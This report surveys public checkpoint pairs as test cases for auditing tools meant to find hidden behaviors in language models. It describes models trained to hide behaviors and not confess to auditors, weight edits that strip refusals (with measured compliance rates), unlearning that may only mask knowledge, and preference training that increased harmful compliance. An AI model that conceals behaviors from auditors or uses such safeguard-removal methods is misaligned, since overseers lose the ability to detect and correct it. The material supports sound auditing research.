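# Public base and fine-tuned model pairs as tests of auditing methods

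## What a checkpoint pair is and what a test of an auditing tool needs

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its output depends on its weights, the adjustable numbers (often billions of them) that set how strongly each unit of the network affects the units after it. Training adjusts the weights, usually in several stages, and developers can save them at any point as a checkpoint. When someone makes a new checkpoint from an existing one, by training it further or editing its weights directly, the two form a checkpoint pair, which is one model before and after a change.

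Many such pairs are free to download, and the developer has often described at least part of the change. This makes them attractive to people who build auditing tools, which are methods for finding behaviors in a model that the auditor hasn't been told about. To learn whether a tool works, its builders have to try it on models where somebody already knows what it should find.

### How developers make an assistant

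The developer first pre-trains the network on an enormous amount of text, using an algorithm that adjusts the weights so that the network gets better at predicting what comes next. The result, called a base model, holds a great deal of information, but it only continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions in the same style.

Everything after this point is post-training. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example answers. A preference stage follows, often using direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of answers to the same request and shifts it toward the preferred one. Reinforcement learning usually comes last and rewards outputs that people like or that a program can verify, such as a correct sum. The result is an instruction-tuned model, which answers requests as an assistant.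 The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes pre-training as the stage that uses data and computing power, and post-training as the stage that uses human labor.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI trained its Olmo 3 models. The base models were pre-trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), then trained on 100 billion tokens of selected material such as mathematics and code, and then on 50 or 100 billion more to extend the length of text they can handle. Post-training followed, with SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. For the larger model, the whole process took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors. The base model took about 47 of those days and post-training took nine, including repeated runs of each post-training stage with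 different settings.

So most of what a user would recognize as the assistant's manner comes from fine-tuning, the last and much smaller stage of training. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) suppose that because fine-tuning uses so little computation compared with pre-training, it mostly reweights behaviors the model already has. If they are right, the difference between the checkpoints from before and after fine-tuning should be easier to study than either checkpoint alone.

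Ettinger and colleagues publish the intermediate steps of a model's development so that other people can intervene at any stage and trace the model's reasoning back to its training data. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model built on AMD hardware, gives similar reasons for releasing a checkpoint from every major stage, saying that this lets others reproduce, audit and extend the work. Many developers publish only a base model and a finished assistant, or the assistant alone.

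Researchers already use these releases heavily. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how post-training changes what models do with the information they hold, compared base and final checkpoints for six models from four developers and followed three of the six stage by stage. The order of stages varied. Apertus 1.5, one of the three, went through reinforcement learning before DPO. Olmo 3 branches from a single 7-billion-parameter base model into a line for explicit reasoning, a line for conversation, and a line that skips SFT, so one base model can be the "before" of several pairs.

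Outsiders also make pairs by publishing refusal-removed models, whose weights are edited so that the model refuses fewer requests; quantized copies, which store the same weights at lower numerical precision; and domain-tuned models, which are trained further in one field, such as medicine or law.

### What there is to compare

The simplest way to compare the two checkpoints is to read their written answers side by side. A more detailed way is to compare the scores behind those answers. At each step, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, for how well it would continue the text. A standard formula converts logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all. A program then picks the next token, often by a random draw weighted by these probabilities. Kocher and colleagues define the logit difference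 for a token as its logit in the fine-tuned model minus its logit in the base model, after the same preceding text. A positive value means that fine-tuning raised that token's score. Such shifts can be present long before they are large enough to change what the model writes.

The network computes activations on the way to its logits. These are lists of numbers that represent the text so far, with one list for each token position at each layer. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) stress in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI agents vary from run to run, that the weights stay fixed for a given checkpoint while the activations change with every context. An activation shows what information is present at some point in the computation, but not necessarily what the model will write. *PatchLens* (2026) explains for non-specialists that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks highest at layer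 10.

People cannot read raw activations directly. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that splits each activation into a handful of features from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that single features will match recognizable ideas, such as "legal text" or "refusal". The autoencoder approximates an activation *h* by *b* + *Dz*, where *D* is the dictionary, *b* is a constant, and *z* gives the amount of each feature. Training rewards a close approximation and penalizes a *z* with too many active entries, but it does not guarantee that the model computes with the resulting features. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a review of 138 studies, treats a feature's label as a hypothesis that needs testing on fresh examples, including ones that nearly fit the label.

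### Why the answer has to be known

An auditing tool is meant to help an auditor (a person or another language model) find behaviors that ordinary tests miss because those tests detect only what their designers thought to measure. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, add that a small change in a prompt can produce a large change in the response, so an auditor who has not guessed the right situation may see nothing wrong.

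Some of an auditing tool's findings about a new model can be checked. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) did this for model diffing, the branch of auditing that looks for what changed between two models. Its two methods proposed differences from both models' answers to 1,000 real user prompts, and a language model then judged each proposal on 500 held-out prompts. This procedure exposes false findings but, as Kempf and colleagues acknowledge, not omissions, because no score goes down if both methods miss a true difference. Omissions are the more important error for a tool meant to catch what people overlook, and counting them requires an answer key that lists the true differences.

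### What a good test needs

The answer key has to be right, which is hard to ensure even for someone who made the change on purpose. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, released 56 models that they had trained to have hidden behaviors. They note that they left the original model's own quirks in place, so an auditor may report something true and still be marked wrong. A behavior in the key may also be faint. Before using some of these models, Kane and colleagues checked how clearly each one showed its documented behavior, using preregistered criteria, and went ahead with seven. A public pair comes with no key, so the tester has to assemble one from release notes, training data and measurements.

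Realistic training matters because test models may carry unusual traces of their training method. A tool can score well by detecting those traces and then fail on an ordinary commercial model, which lacks them. Realistic training is the clearest advantage of public pairs, because developers trained these models for use, with the mixed data and successive stages of real post-training.

The behavior should not be obvious, or the tool gets credit for finding something a short conversation would reveal. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) showed samples of each model's ordinary output to a language model that did not know what it was looking for, and dropped from their main results a group of models whose behavior it could partly guess. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their models at first often confessed when asked. A model competent at hiding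 misbehavior presumably would not do this, so they trained the models not to confess. But the behavior must still appear somewhere the tool can examine. One of the models that Kempf and colleagues examined had been trained to assume that its user is a woman. It never stated this assumption in response to their prompts, so no method that reads only answers could have found it from those prompts.

A success rate means little without a comparison auditor who works under the same conditions but lacks the tool. Kocher and colleagues let the same language-model agent question both checkpoints in both conditions, and varied only whether it received the list of tokens from their tool. Without such a comparison, a tool that lowers the success rate can look modestly successful. In the tests by Sheshadri and colleagues, an agent with only ordinary chat found the hidden behavior in 35.5% of runs, while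 the same agent with a tool meant to push the model toward honesty found it in 22.3%.

Finally, the test needs enough independent cases, and these are easy to overcount. The 56 AuditBench models cover 14 behaviors, and the main results come from one original model. Sheshadri and colleagues ran their agent 16 times on each model with each tool, which makes the estimate for that model more precise but cannot show how the tool would do on a different one. Public releases are also easy to overcount. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a study of whether post-training makes models invent more references, uses three series of open checkpoints that run from base model to final assistant. Two of the series start from Llama 3.1 models of different sizes and share one training recipe, so the three series cover two families of base model and two recipes.

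### Checkpoint pairs as natural experiments

Social scientists often have to learn from changes that other people made. *Natural Experiments* (Titiunik, 2020) gives two examples. In Texas, state senators drew lots to decide who would serve two years before the next election and who would serve four, which let researchers compare how the two groups behaved in office. In Copenhagen, officials picked four of the city's fifteen districts to try out local administration, and a researcher later compared turnout there with turnout elsewhere in a referendum on the scheme. The researchers controlled neither assignment, and only the one in Texas was random.

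People use the term "natural experiment" loosely, as Titiunik complains. It most often refers to cases like Copenhagen, where nobody randomized the change, but it affected some units and not others for reasons nearly unrelated to anything else that could affect the result. The researcher can then treat the change "as if" it were random. Titiunik thinks this analogy is misleading and proposes a stricter definition. The researcher must not have designed or carried out the assignment or know its exact rule, and some outside factor must have made it partly a matter of chance. Even chance assignment, under this definition, does not guarantee that the two groups were alike to begin with.

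Most checkpoint pairs meet the condition only in part. The tester did not make the change, and both checkpoints share an ancestor, which removes many differences between them. But developers choose what to change, and they usually change many things at once. Under Titiunik's definition, a pair produced by deliberate choice would not qualify and would be an ordinary observational comparison. The looser sense is still a useful standard, because a pair's value depends on how much else changed along with the thing of interest.

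A public base model and its fine-tuned version often differ by several training changes at once. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), a study of forecasting by language models, includes a comparison of Meta's base and instruction-tuned models. The change between them combines training on human feedback, instruction tuning, safety filtering and adjustments to format, and Meta releases no checkpoints from in between. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) draws the same conclusion about ten public base-and-instruct pairs, which show how varied the effects of post-training are but cannot identify which part of the recipe caused any of them. Releases with a checkpoint for every stage narrow down the possible causes, but a single stage can still combine several changes. In the DPO stage of Olmo 3's conversational model, for instance, Ettinger and colleagues both added preference data from longer conversations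 and pushed the model toward shorter answers. Outsiders usually cannot make the comparison for closed commercial models because they cannot get the base model.

How much this matters depends on what the tester wants to conclude. An audit can succeed by finding a behavior without explaining which training step produced it. But the tester can still be wrong about what the tool detected. If a model began to refuse requests in the same training step in which it learned the chat format, a tool that responds only to the format will flag that pair, and a careless tester will record that it detects refusals. Anything else that changed along with the behavior and could explain the result is a confound.

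A true experiment avoids the problem by holding everything else fixed. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), researchers put a treated and a control version of a small OLMo 2 model through the same later stages of training, with byte-identical datasets and with settings that differed only in details such as file names and the starting model. Few groups can do that from the beginning of pre-training. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) notes that the findings from one project often cannot justify the cost of training a general-purpose model from scratch, and proposes running many experiments inside a single training run. Researchers can also download a ready-made pair instead of training one.

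The main alternative, a model organism, falls between these two in cost. It is a model that researchers deliberately train to show a particular behavior so they can study it, as with the AuditBench models. Its makers usually start from a finished assistant and give it a short course of extra training, so they know what they tried to put in and can train a matching control without it, but they lose some realism. Short, narrow training can damage a model or leave obvious traces in its activations, and Szablewski and colleagues found that how easily tools uncover a behavior depends strongly on the training method. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, therefore ask for proof that the behavior is present and say the model should also keep the general abilities of the one it came from, with text and activations that look natural beside that model's on everyday prompts.

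## Choosing base and instruction-tuned pairs

Testers can download many existing pairs instead of making their own, but developers differ greatly in how much they publish about the training. Testers need those details to check whether an audit's findings are correct.

### What the main families release

Ettinger and colleagues distinguish open-weight models, whose developers release finished checkpoints and little else, from fully open models, whose developers also release the training data and code. Qwen, Llama and Gemma are open-weight.

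Alibaba released the weights of its Qwen3.8 models in August 2026, including one with 2.4 trillion parameters. According to 华尔街见闻's *2.4T参数，Qwen 3.8模型开源，国产超大模型架构走向趋同*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, the release of that model covered only its architecture, post-training, inference setup and license terms. For the smaller Qwen3.8-27B, 每日经济新闻's *阿里千问正式开源Qwen3.8系列模型* (2026), a short notice in a Chinese business paper, says the model is much better than Qwen3.6-27B at coding and office work and has a setting that matches the depth of its reasoning to the difficulty of the task. A tester also needs to know about changes that are not selling points. Some Qwen assistants also lack a public base model. Qwen 3 has one at 8 billion parameters but, as Ettinger and colleagues note, none at 32 billion.

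The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) made Tülu 3 by post-training Meta's Llama 3.1 base model, and published its SFT, DPO and final checkpoints along with its SFT data. The SFT and DPO checkpoints partly make up for the lack of intermediate checkpoints between Meta's base and instruction-tuned versions. The base model can be paired with either Meta's instruction-tuned version, whose recipe is private, or Tülu 3, whose recipe is open.

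Google releases Gemma as pretrained and instruction-tuned checkpoints. Its report on Gemma 2 describes filtering the pretraining text to make both checkpoints less likely to produce harmful content. Commenters quote that passage under *Base LLMs refuse too*, a 2024 LessWrong post. Because the filtering affected both checkpoints, a tester should leave it out of the answer key of differences between them.

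| Release | Checkpoints between base and assistant | Training data and code | Changes the developer reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and 3.1 | SFT and DPO; also an early reinforcement-learning checkpoint for OLMo 2 1B | Public | For Olmo 3, scores on 20 benchmarks after each stage |
| Llama 3.1 | None from Meta; SFT and DPO from Ai2's Tülu 3 | Meta's data private; Tülu 3's SFT data public | Instruction following, safety and format, all in one step |
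| Qwen3.8 | None described | Data private | Better coding and office work, adjustable reasoning depth |
| Gemma 2 | None | Data private | Less harmful output, partly from filtered pretraining text |

Other groups also publish their data. Stanford's Marin, the Swiss Apertus and LLM360's K2-V2 all come with checkpoints from several phases of pretraining, and Apertus and K2-V2 also have instruction-tuned versions.

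Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* announced the newest fully open family on November 30, 2026. It has five base models, from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, with 1,707 intermediate checkpoints, but no assistant model. A tester could compare checkpoints from different points in pretraining, or post-train one of the small models and keep a full record. Four-fifths of Olmicro's layers are recurrent, so a tool built for ordinary transformer models may need changes to run on it.

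### The Olmo releases

For Olmo 3, Ai2 publishes the pretraining text (Dolma 3), the post-training examples (Dolci), the training and evaluation code, and the training logs. A tester who suspects that some behavior came from DPO can read the preferred and rejected answers in the DPO dataset.

*Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), a study of post-training, lists ten chains of open checkpoints, most of them from Ai2. The chain for the smaller conversational model starts at the base model, Olmo-3-1025-7B, and continues through Olmo-3-7B-Instruct-SFT and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct-DPO to Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, which was also trained with reinforcement learning. The study records the exact snapshot of every checkpoint it used. Other testers should do the same, because a developer can replace the files published under a model's name.

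This chain leaves out a step, because Ettinger and colleagues started the conversational model's SFT from the SFT checkpoint of their reasoning model, not from the base model. They did this because it raised the average benchmark score by 3.3 points in a trial. The pair of the base model and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct-SFT therefore spans two rounds of training, the first on about 2.3 million examples with written-out reasoning and the second on about 2.2 million examples without it. The conversational model's answers contain no reasoning traces, so a tester who read only the answers would have no reason to suspect the extra round.

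Ettinger and colleagues ran reinforcement learning from two DPO candidates, one with the best average score and one that scored slightly lower but did better when staff tried it by hand, and then picked the final model from the results. So it's also worth confirming that the final model was trained from the published DPO checkpoint.

One reason to compare intermediate checkpoints, even when the base model and final assistant are both available, is that the end-to-end comparison combines several changes. For the 7B conversational model, it covers two rounds of SFT, preference training on about 260,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning on chat, math and code. It also includes the switch to a chat format, whereas from SFT onward both checkpoints in a pair are assistants that expect the same format.

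The other reason is that changes can cancel out. These are some of the scores that Ettinger and colleagues report for the 7B conversational model, each averaged over three runs:

| Test | After SFT | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math problems (MATH) | 65.1 | 79.6 | 87.3 |
| Following exact instructions (IFEval) | 81.7 | 82.0 | 85.6 |
| Open-ended chat (AlpacaEval 2) | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
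| Recall of facts (PopQA) | 16.5 | 20.7 | 14.1 |
| Exam knowledge (MMLU) | 67.1 | 69.1 | 69.1 |
| Safety | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 |

On PopQA, the model gains about four points from DPO and loses more than six in reinforcement learning. A tester who compared only the first and last columns would record a small decline and miss both changes. Neither is likely to be random variation, since repeated runs of PopQA typically differ by a fraction of a point. The table also shows which scores did not change. Exam knowledge stays at 69.1 through reinforcement learning, so an auditor who reports that this stage made the model more knowledgeable is probably wrong.

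The training data can also supply entries for the key. Ai2's SFT set for the reasoning model has more than two million examples, including 290 prompts about the model's own identity. The key can therefore include the model's answer when someone asks who made it, which is a small item and easy to check.

The drawback of single-stage pairs is that their differences are smaller. When a tool finds nothing between the SFT and DPO checkpoints, the tool may be weak, or the checkpoints may differ little on the prompts it used. For a change narrower than a whole stage, Ai2 offers the Olmo 3 RL-Zero models, which skip SFT and DPO and come in separate 7B versions for math, code, instruction following and general chat. These versions share a starting point and a method and differ mainly in subject matter, so each can serve as a control for the others.

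Benchmark scores are too coarse to make a complete answer key, even when the developer reports them for every training stage. *How Goodfire used Ai2's open post-training stack to trace unwanted model behavior* (Ai2, 2026) describes how the interpretability company Goodfire examined Olmo 3's preference training (DPO), which had made the model more willing to comply with harmful requests, such as requests for dangerous instructions framed as fiction. Goodfire traced part of the change to individual Dolci examples in which the preferred answer complied and the rejected one did not. The summary safety score barely changes after DPO for the 7B conversational model, though it drops from 92.1 to 88.9 for the 32B version.

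Goodfire also found that preference training made the model more likely to write fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish. This is a real difference, so an auditor who reported it would deserve credit, even though no tester would have thought to put it in an answer key.

### Base models that already behave like assistants

So far this report has used "base model" to mean a model that only continues text. Recent base models fit this definition only roughly, and the answer key has to account for that.

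Developers now put instruction data into the last part of pretraining, which Ettinger and colleagues call midtraining. About 6% of Olmo 3's midtraining mix is instruction data, from Tülu 3's SFT set and from Flan, an older collection of tasks phrased as instructions. Another 8% or so is written-out reasoning. Tülu 3 and Flan also supply prompts for the later SFT stage, so the base model has already trained on some of the material that is supposed to turn it into an assistant. It gets more of the midtraining mix in the next stage, which trains it on longer texts and takes two-thirds of its text from that mix.

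In a trial that held the total amount of text constant, adding the instruction and reasoning data raised the base model's average score from 48.8 to 50.7 and its math score from 43.1 to 48.7. Midtraining as a whole has a much larger effect, raising the 7B base model's math score from 23.5 to 59.8 before any post-training.

An entry such as "learned to follow instructions" or "learned to solve math problems" is therefore wrong for this pair. The tester should run both checkpoints on the same prompts and record how much the behavior increased. With Olmo 3, the tester could also use the checkpoint from before midtraining as the "before" model. That checkpoint is closer to the textbook base model, but the pair then covers one more stage of training.

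Text written by other assistants is harder to track. Some of it enters the training data by accident, because any web crawl made since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 will pick up its answers. Developers add much more on purpose. The sources that Ettinger and colleagues label synthetic make up about 57% of the midtraining mix, and they include quiz questions that GPT-4o mini made from Reddit threads and reasoning that GPT-4.1 and o4-mini wrote. A base model trained on this text can imitate an assistant's phrasing and layout before any instruction tuning. An assistant-like style is therefore a doubtful entry in the answer key until the tester has looked for it in the base model's own output.

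Open pretraining data allow a more direct check of where an ability came from. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes how two researchers estimated the influence of different kinds of Dolma 3 text on Olmo 3's answers to a social reasoning test. Stories and conversational writing had an unusually large influence. The model's score fell further when the researchers made it unlearn the most influential documents in the literature category than when they made it unlearn random ones from that category. Such evidence would give a tester reason to hesitate before crediting post-training with the model's social reasoning.

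Refusals are the most important case for auditing because the entry that seems safest in any answer key, "the assistant refuses harmful requests and the base model doesn't", can be wrong. *Base LLMs refuse too* gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and their chat versions, and counted answers that opened with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" as refusals. The base models refused 48% of the requests on average and the chat versions refused 90%, so the answer key should record this increase. Both groups refused 3% of harmless requests. An auditor who reported that chat training had made these models more likely to refuse harmless requests would therefore be wrong, at least on this measure.

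The post also examined whether the base and chat models refuse in the same way internally. It subtracted a model's average activations on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones to get a single "refusal direction". In the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, removing this direction nearly eliminated refusals, and adding it raised refusals of harmful requests above 88%. For these two pairs, chat training seems to have strengthened a mechanism the base models already had, which fits the guess by Kocher and colleagues that fine-tuning mostly reweights existing behaviors.

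LLaMA 1 7B, whose pretraining data predate ChatGPT, behaved differently from the newer models. Its base version also refused about half of the harmful requests, but its refusals were short and blunt, and it often claimed that it didn't understand or couldn't help. Its chat version, Vicuna, gave long moralizing explanations. Removing the refusal direction did not stop the base model from refusing. The post suggests that one explanation for the contrast is ChatGPT text leaking into the newer models' pretraining data, but notes that LLaMA 1 may simply be less capable. In either case, the key for this pair needs to record how the model refuses as well as how often.

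Some commenters doubted that the newer models were really base models. They quoted the Qwen2 report, which describes adding "high-quality multi-task instruction data" to pretraining, and suspected the same of Qwen 1.5. The Olmo 3 data, published a year later, make it more plausible that base models pick up refusals from instruction data. Ai2 reused safety prompts from Tülu 3, so the Tülu 3 examples in midtraining probably also taught the Olmo 3 base model something about refusing.

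But instruction data cannot fully explain why base models refuse. The post's comments include a test of Pythia 12B, an older model trained on a public collection of text, which refused 13% of the harmful requests. When the prompt opened with a sentence describing a helpful and polite assistant, the model refused all of them, though many refusals were of the "I don't know how" kind. Refusing is a reasonable guess at what an assistant in a transcript would do next. A base model's refusal rate therefore depends heavily on the prompt, so the key should record the prompt with the rate.

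### One stage, all of post-training, or two versions

The default choice should be two checkpoints one training stage apart in a fully open series, such as Olmo 3's SFT and DPO models or its DPO and final models. The tester can read the training data, measure both models in the same format, and say with some confidence what a tool has detected. Such a pair is the right choice for developing a tool and for supporting any claim that a tool detects one kind of change rather than another.

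A pair that spans the whole of post-training is the better choice for testing whether a tool can cope with the kind of large, messy change commercial developers make. It is usually the only choice with Qwen, Llama and Gemma. The list of measured differences will be incomplete, so the tester should score the tool on how many of them it finds, and shouldn't count a finding as false just because it isn't listed. A tool that misses the large differences in such a pair is unlikely to do well on subtler ones.

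Two successive versions of a product are a suitable pair for a company whose supplier has updated a model it already uses. Both checkpoints are assistants, which avoids the problem of the half-trained base model. But the tester has to check that the later version was developed from the earlier one, and version numbers don't reliably show this. The comparison of Qwen3.8-27B with Qwen3.6-27B in 每日经济新闻 covers their performance, not whether one was developed from the other. Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B has no 32B predecessor, since Ai2 made it by applying the 7B model's recipe to the larger base.

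Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, by contrast, is an ideal case. According to Ai2's announcement of Olmo 3.1 (2025), the institute resumed the reinforcement-learning run behind Olmo 3 Think 32B and continued it for another 21 days on the same dataset. The announcement lists gains in math, reasoning, coding and instruction following. The technical report by Ettinger and colleagues puts the longer run at 2,300 steps instead of 750 and says that most other benchmarks stayed largely unchanged, apart from a five-point drop in open-ended chat. But the report's results show the safety score rising from 68.8 to 83.6, a larger gain than on any other score except one test of instruction following. A tester who based the answer key on the developer's summary would have marked an auditor wrong for reporting that gain.

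## Choosing pairs in which refusals, knowledge or political answers were changed

Some public models were fine-tuned to change one thing rather than to create a new assistant. Their makers wanted them to stop refusing requests, forget a topic, or answer political questions that the original developer had trained the model to avoid. The stated purpose gives the tester a first entry for the answer key, but the tester still has to check that the change worked and look for other changes that came with it.

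### Models edited to refuse less

Editing a model's weights to weaken refusal usually involves no further training. The edited copy keeps the original's chat format and training history, so the pair avoids the main confounds in comparing a base model with its assistant version. 10a Labs' census *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 compressed copies published between January 2024 and March 2026 on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models.

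10a Labs calls a model "uncensored" whether its makers edited the weights, fine-tuned it on data without refusals, or merged it with another model. The Venice edition of Dolphin Mistral 24B combined fine-tuning with weight editing, and its reported refusal rate of 2.2% doesn't show how much each contributed. Even a copy that looks like a pure edit may include some training. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) used refusal-removed copies from a prolific uploader and describes them as edited and then lightly fine-tuned to repair any damage. A tester who wants a narrow change should look for a copy without such repairs and avoid compressed copies, since compression adds a second change. The tester should also save the files, because one of the three largest redistributors has disappeared from Hugging Face since 10a Labs collected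 its data.

The tester also has to measure the refusal rate of the exact copy being used, since copies of the same model can differ widely. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) gave 972 harmful prompts to ten instruction-tuned models and edited copies of each, and used an automatic judge to identify refusals. The original Olmo 3.1 32B refused 84.1% of the prompts. Four copies that Young edited in different ways refused between 10.8% and 68.3%, and a copy published by someone else refused 0.7%. Two public copies of Qwen3.8-27B refused 1.4% and 26.4%. One edit of Gemma 4 31B failed, slightly raising the model's refusal rate. When Young repeated the edits on two smaller models and changed little except the random seed, refusal rates typically changed by about nine percentage points.

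The measured rate also depends on how refusals are counted. For the edited models, counting stock phrases near the start of each answer gave rates that differed from the judge's by 7 points on average, some higher and some lower. Young had no human labels to check which method was right. An answer that isn't a refusal also isn't necessarily harmful. A second classifier rated only about three-quarters of the non-refusals from the larger edited models as harmful, and some of the rest may have been evasive or useless. "Refuses less" is therefore a safer entry for the key than "helps with harmful requests", which needs its own measurement.

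Tests of general ability mostly show small losses. Across Young's 42 main edited models, the average score on five benchmarks changed by between -4.2 and +0.9 points, although one copy of OLMo 2 32B lost 13 points on a coding test. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found that models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests before their safeguards were removed and with up to 95% afterwards. Their scores on a test of hazardous biology knowledge did not change significantly. An auditor would therefore be wrong to report that such an edit had taught a model dangerous biology, because the edit made the model more willing to answer without much changing what it knew.

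Accuracy can fall in areas that the usual benchmarks don't cover. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) removed refusals from a Llama model so that it could work with court documents. Scores for general knowledge, common sense and instruction following changed by at most one point, and translation quality hardly changed. But the model lost 7.1 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. The study also tested a public copy of the same Llama model with refusals removed, using a standard set of harmful requests. The requests succeeded 14.5% of the time on the original model, 55.5% on the study's own version and 82.5% on the public copy.

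The edit can change tone as well. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) tested models from two families, and copies of them with refusal removed, on a harmless decision task. In both families the edited copies made more optimistic decisions, justified them at greater length and used fewer words of uncertainty. Expressed confidence rose in one family and fell in the other. The originals had not refused any of 10,800 decisions, so the shifts can't simply come from the copies answering questions that the originals refused. The study attributes the shifts to the removal of refusal. But its copies came from the same uploader as those that Casademunt and colleagues used, and if these copies also had repair training, that could explain part of the effect.

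A model with its refusals removed is an easy first check for most auditing tools. A handful of harmful prompts will expose the change, so a tool that misses it is probably broken. The tester can make the task harder by allowing only harmless prompts and asking the auditor to find the side effects. One fairly dependable side effect is that the model refuses fewer harmless requests. This drop was significant in 41 of Young's 42 main models, compared with their originals.

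Documentation of these copies ranges from none to nearly complete. Young has published most of the edited models along with their settings, run logs and the judge's verdict on each answer, which makes them better documented than most copies. A set of copies may be less varied than it looks, because a single automated tool produced 54% of the new uncensored models in early 2026, according to 10a Labs. Spreading such models further also risks harm, since 10a Labs classed a quarter of the 1,643 applications it found using them as explicitly malicious.

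### Models with extra safety training

Other researchers have instead trained models to make their refusals harder to remove, and Young reviews several of these defenses. One used adversarial training on Llama 3 8B and cut the success rate of an attack on its refusals from 53% to 10%. Another trained models to spread the signs of refusal over more of the answer, so that later weight editing lowered their refusal rates by at most 10%, compared with 70–80% for ordinary models. A 1.7-billion-parameter model also has checkpoints that received different amounts of safety training during pretraining, and the checkpoint with the full safety training resisted editing best.

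These models were built to behave differently under attack. On everyday prompts, the hardened model and its original may behave much alike, so an auditor who only chats with them could miss the change even with a good tool. The pairs are better suited to testing tools that stress a model, for example by editing its weights or altering its activations. The answer key should name the attack as well as the result, because protection against one attack may not carry over to another. In one test that Young cites, a stronger attack still succeeded 79–98% of the time against models trained to resist harmful fine-tuning, compared with 99% against an undefended model.

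Testers who want a safety change that shows up in ordinary use can use Olmo 3 Think 32B and Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, but they should choose the judge carefully. Young's study used WildGuard, which has the same developer as the Olmo models, and the supervised fine-tuning data for both OLMo 2 and Olmo 3.1 include about 50,000 prompts from WildGuard's training dataset. Young therefore checked the results with a judge from another company. In one comparison between the two Olmo generations, the difference was 36.9 points with WildGuard and 32.3 with the other judge, so the overlap probably didn't create the effect.

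### Models trained to forget a topic

Unlearning is training meant to remove one area of knowledge and leave the rest intact. It appeals to testers because the answer key starts with a single topic that the auditor has no particular reason to ask about.

The best-known example is the Harry Potter model, which Microsoft researchers made from Llama 2 7B Chat in 2023. They replaced names and terms specific to the books with generic ones and trained the model on the resulting text, hoping it would continue a sentence about Hogwarts as if it had never been trained on the novels. They then measured how much knowledge of the books its continuations still showed, and ran standard benchmarks to check that it had kept its general abilities.

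Zephyr-RMU, from 2024, has a more serious target, which is knowledge that could help someone carry out a biological or cyber attack. Its training disrupts the model's activations on text about those subjects while keeping activations on other text close to the original model's. In its makers' tests, its score fell to near the level of guessing on multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge but dropped only slightly on a general exam.

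The circuit-breaker models, also from 2024, often appear in the same tests. Their training acts on the internal representations that lead to harmful output, so that the model breaks off when it begins to produce some. Their makers measured how often attacks succeeded and whether the model remained useful. A tester who wrote "has lost its knowledge of weapons" in the key for this pair would be claiming an effect that the training was not meant to have.

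That entry would be doubtful for the other two models as well. A low score on questions about a topic shows that the model no longer answers them correctly in that format. The information may be gone, or it may still be in the weights with something preventing its use. *Watch the Weights* (2025), which detects unlearned topics from changes in the weights, found that both Zephyr-RMU and the circuit-breaker models produced nonsense when asked about the topics they were supposed to have unlearned. A model that had never been trained on a topic would more likely reply that it didn't know or give a fluent wrong answer. The nonsense suggests that training disrupted the model's output on the topic, which could happen whether or not the knowledge survived.

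Training other than unlearning can also stop a model from producing something it still contains. In one study that Young cites, preference training made a model less toxic by teaching it to bypass its ability to produce toxic text, which remained in place. Casademunt and colleagues found that a model that rarely gave the facts about a censored topic gave many more after fine-tuning on unrelated material, so it must already have contained those facts.

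The key should record only that the model no longer produces certain answers to certain prompts. Before claiming that the model has lost the knowledge, the tester would have to look for it in other ways, such as changing the question format, training the model briefly on unrelated data, or examining its activations. Even then, failing to find the knowledge wouldn't prove that it was gone.

These pairs test whether a tool can find a narrow change without a hint about its subject. Reading answers to everyday requests will probably not be enough, because few such requests touch on Harry Potter or virology. The purpose and method of each change are well documented, and the change is narrower than anything in ordinary post-training. However, all three models are small and fairly old, and researchers made them to demonstrate a technique, so they are closer in realism to model organisms than to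 an assistant that a company trained for its customers.

### Models trained to avoid political topics

Qwen, DeepSeek and MiniMax, three Chinese families of open-weight models, often refuse questions about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, or answer them with falsehoods. They sometimes answer the same questions correctly, which shows that they have the knowledge. Earlier tests of whether a tool can extract hidden knowledge had used models trained to hide something, such as the three other families in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025). Casademunt and colleagues saw that the censored Chinese models could serve the same purpose without special training.

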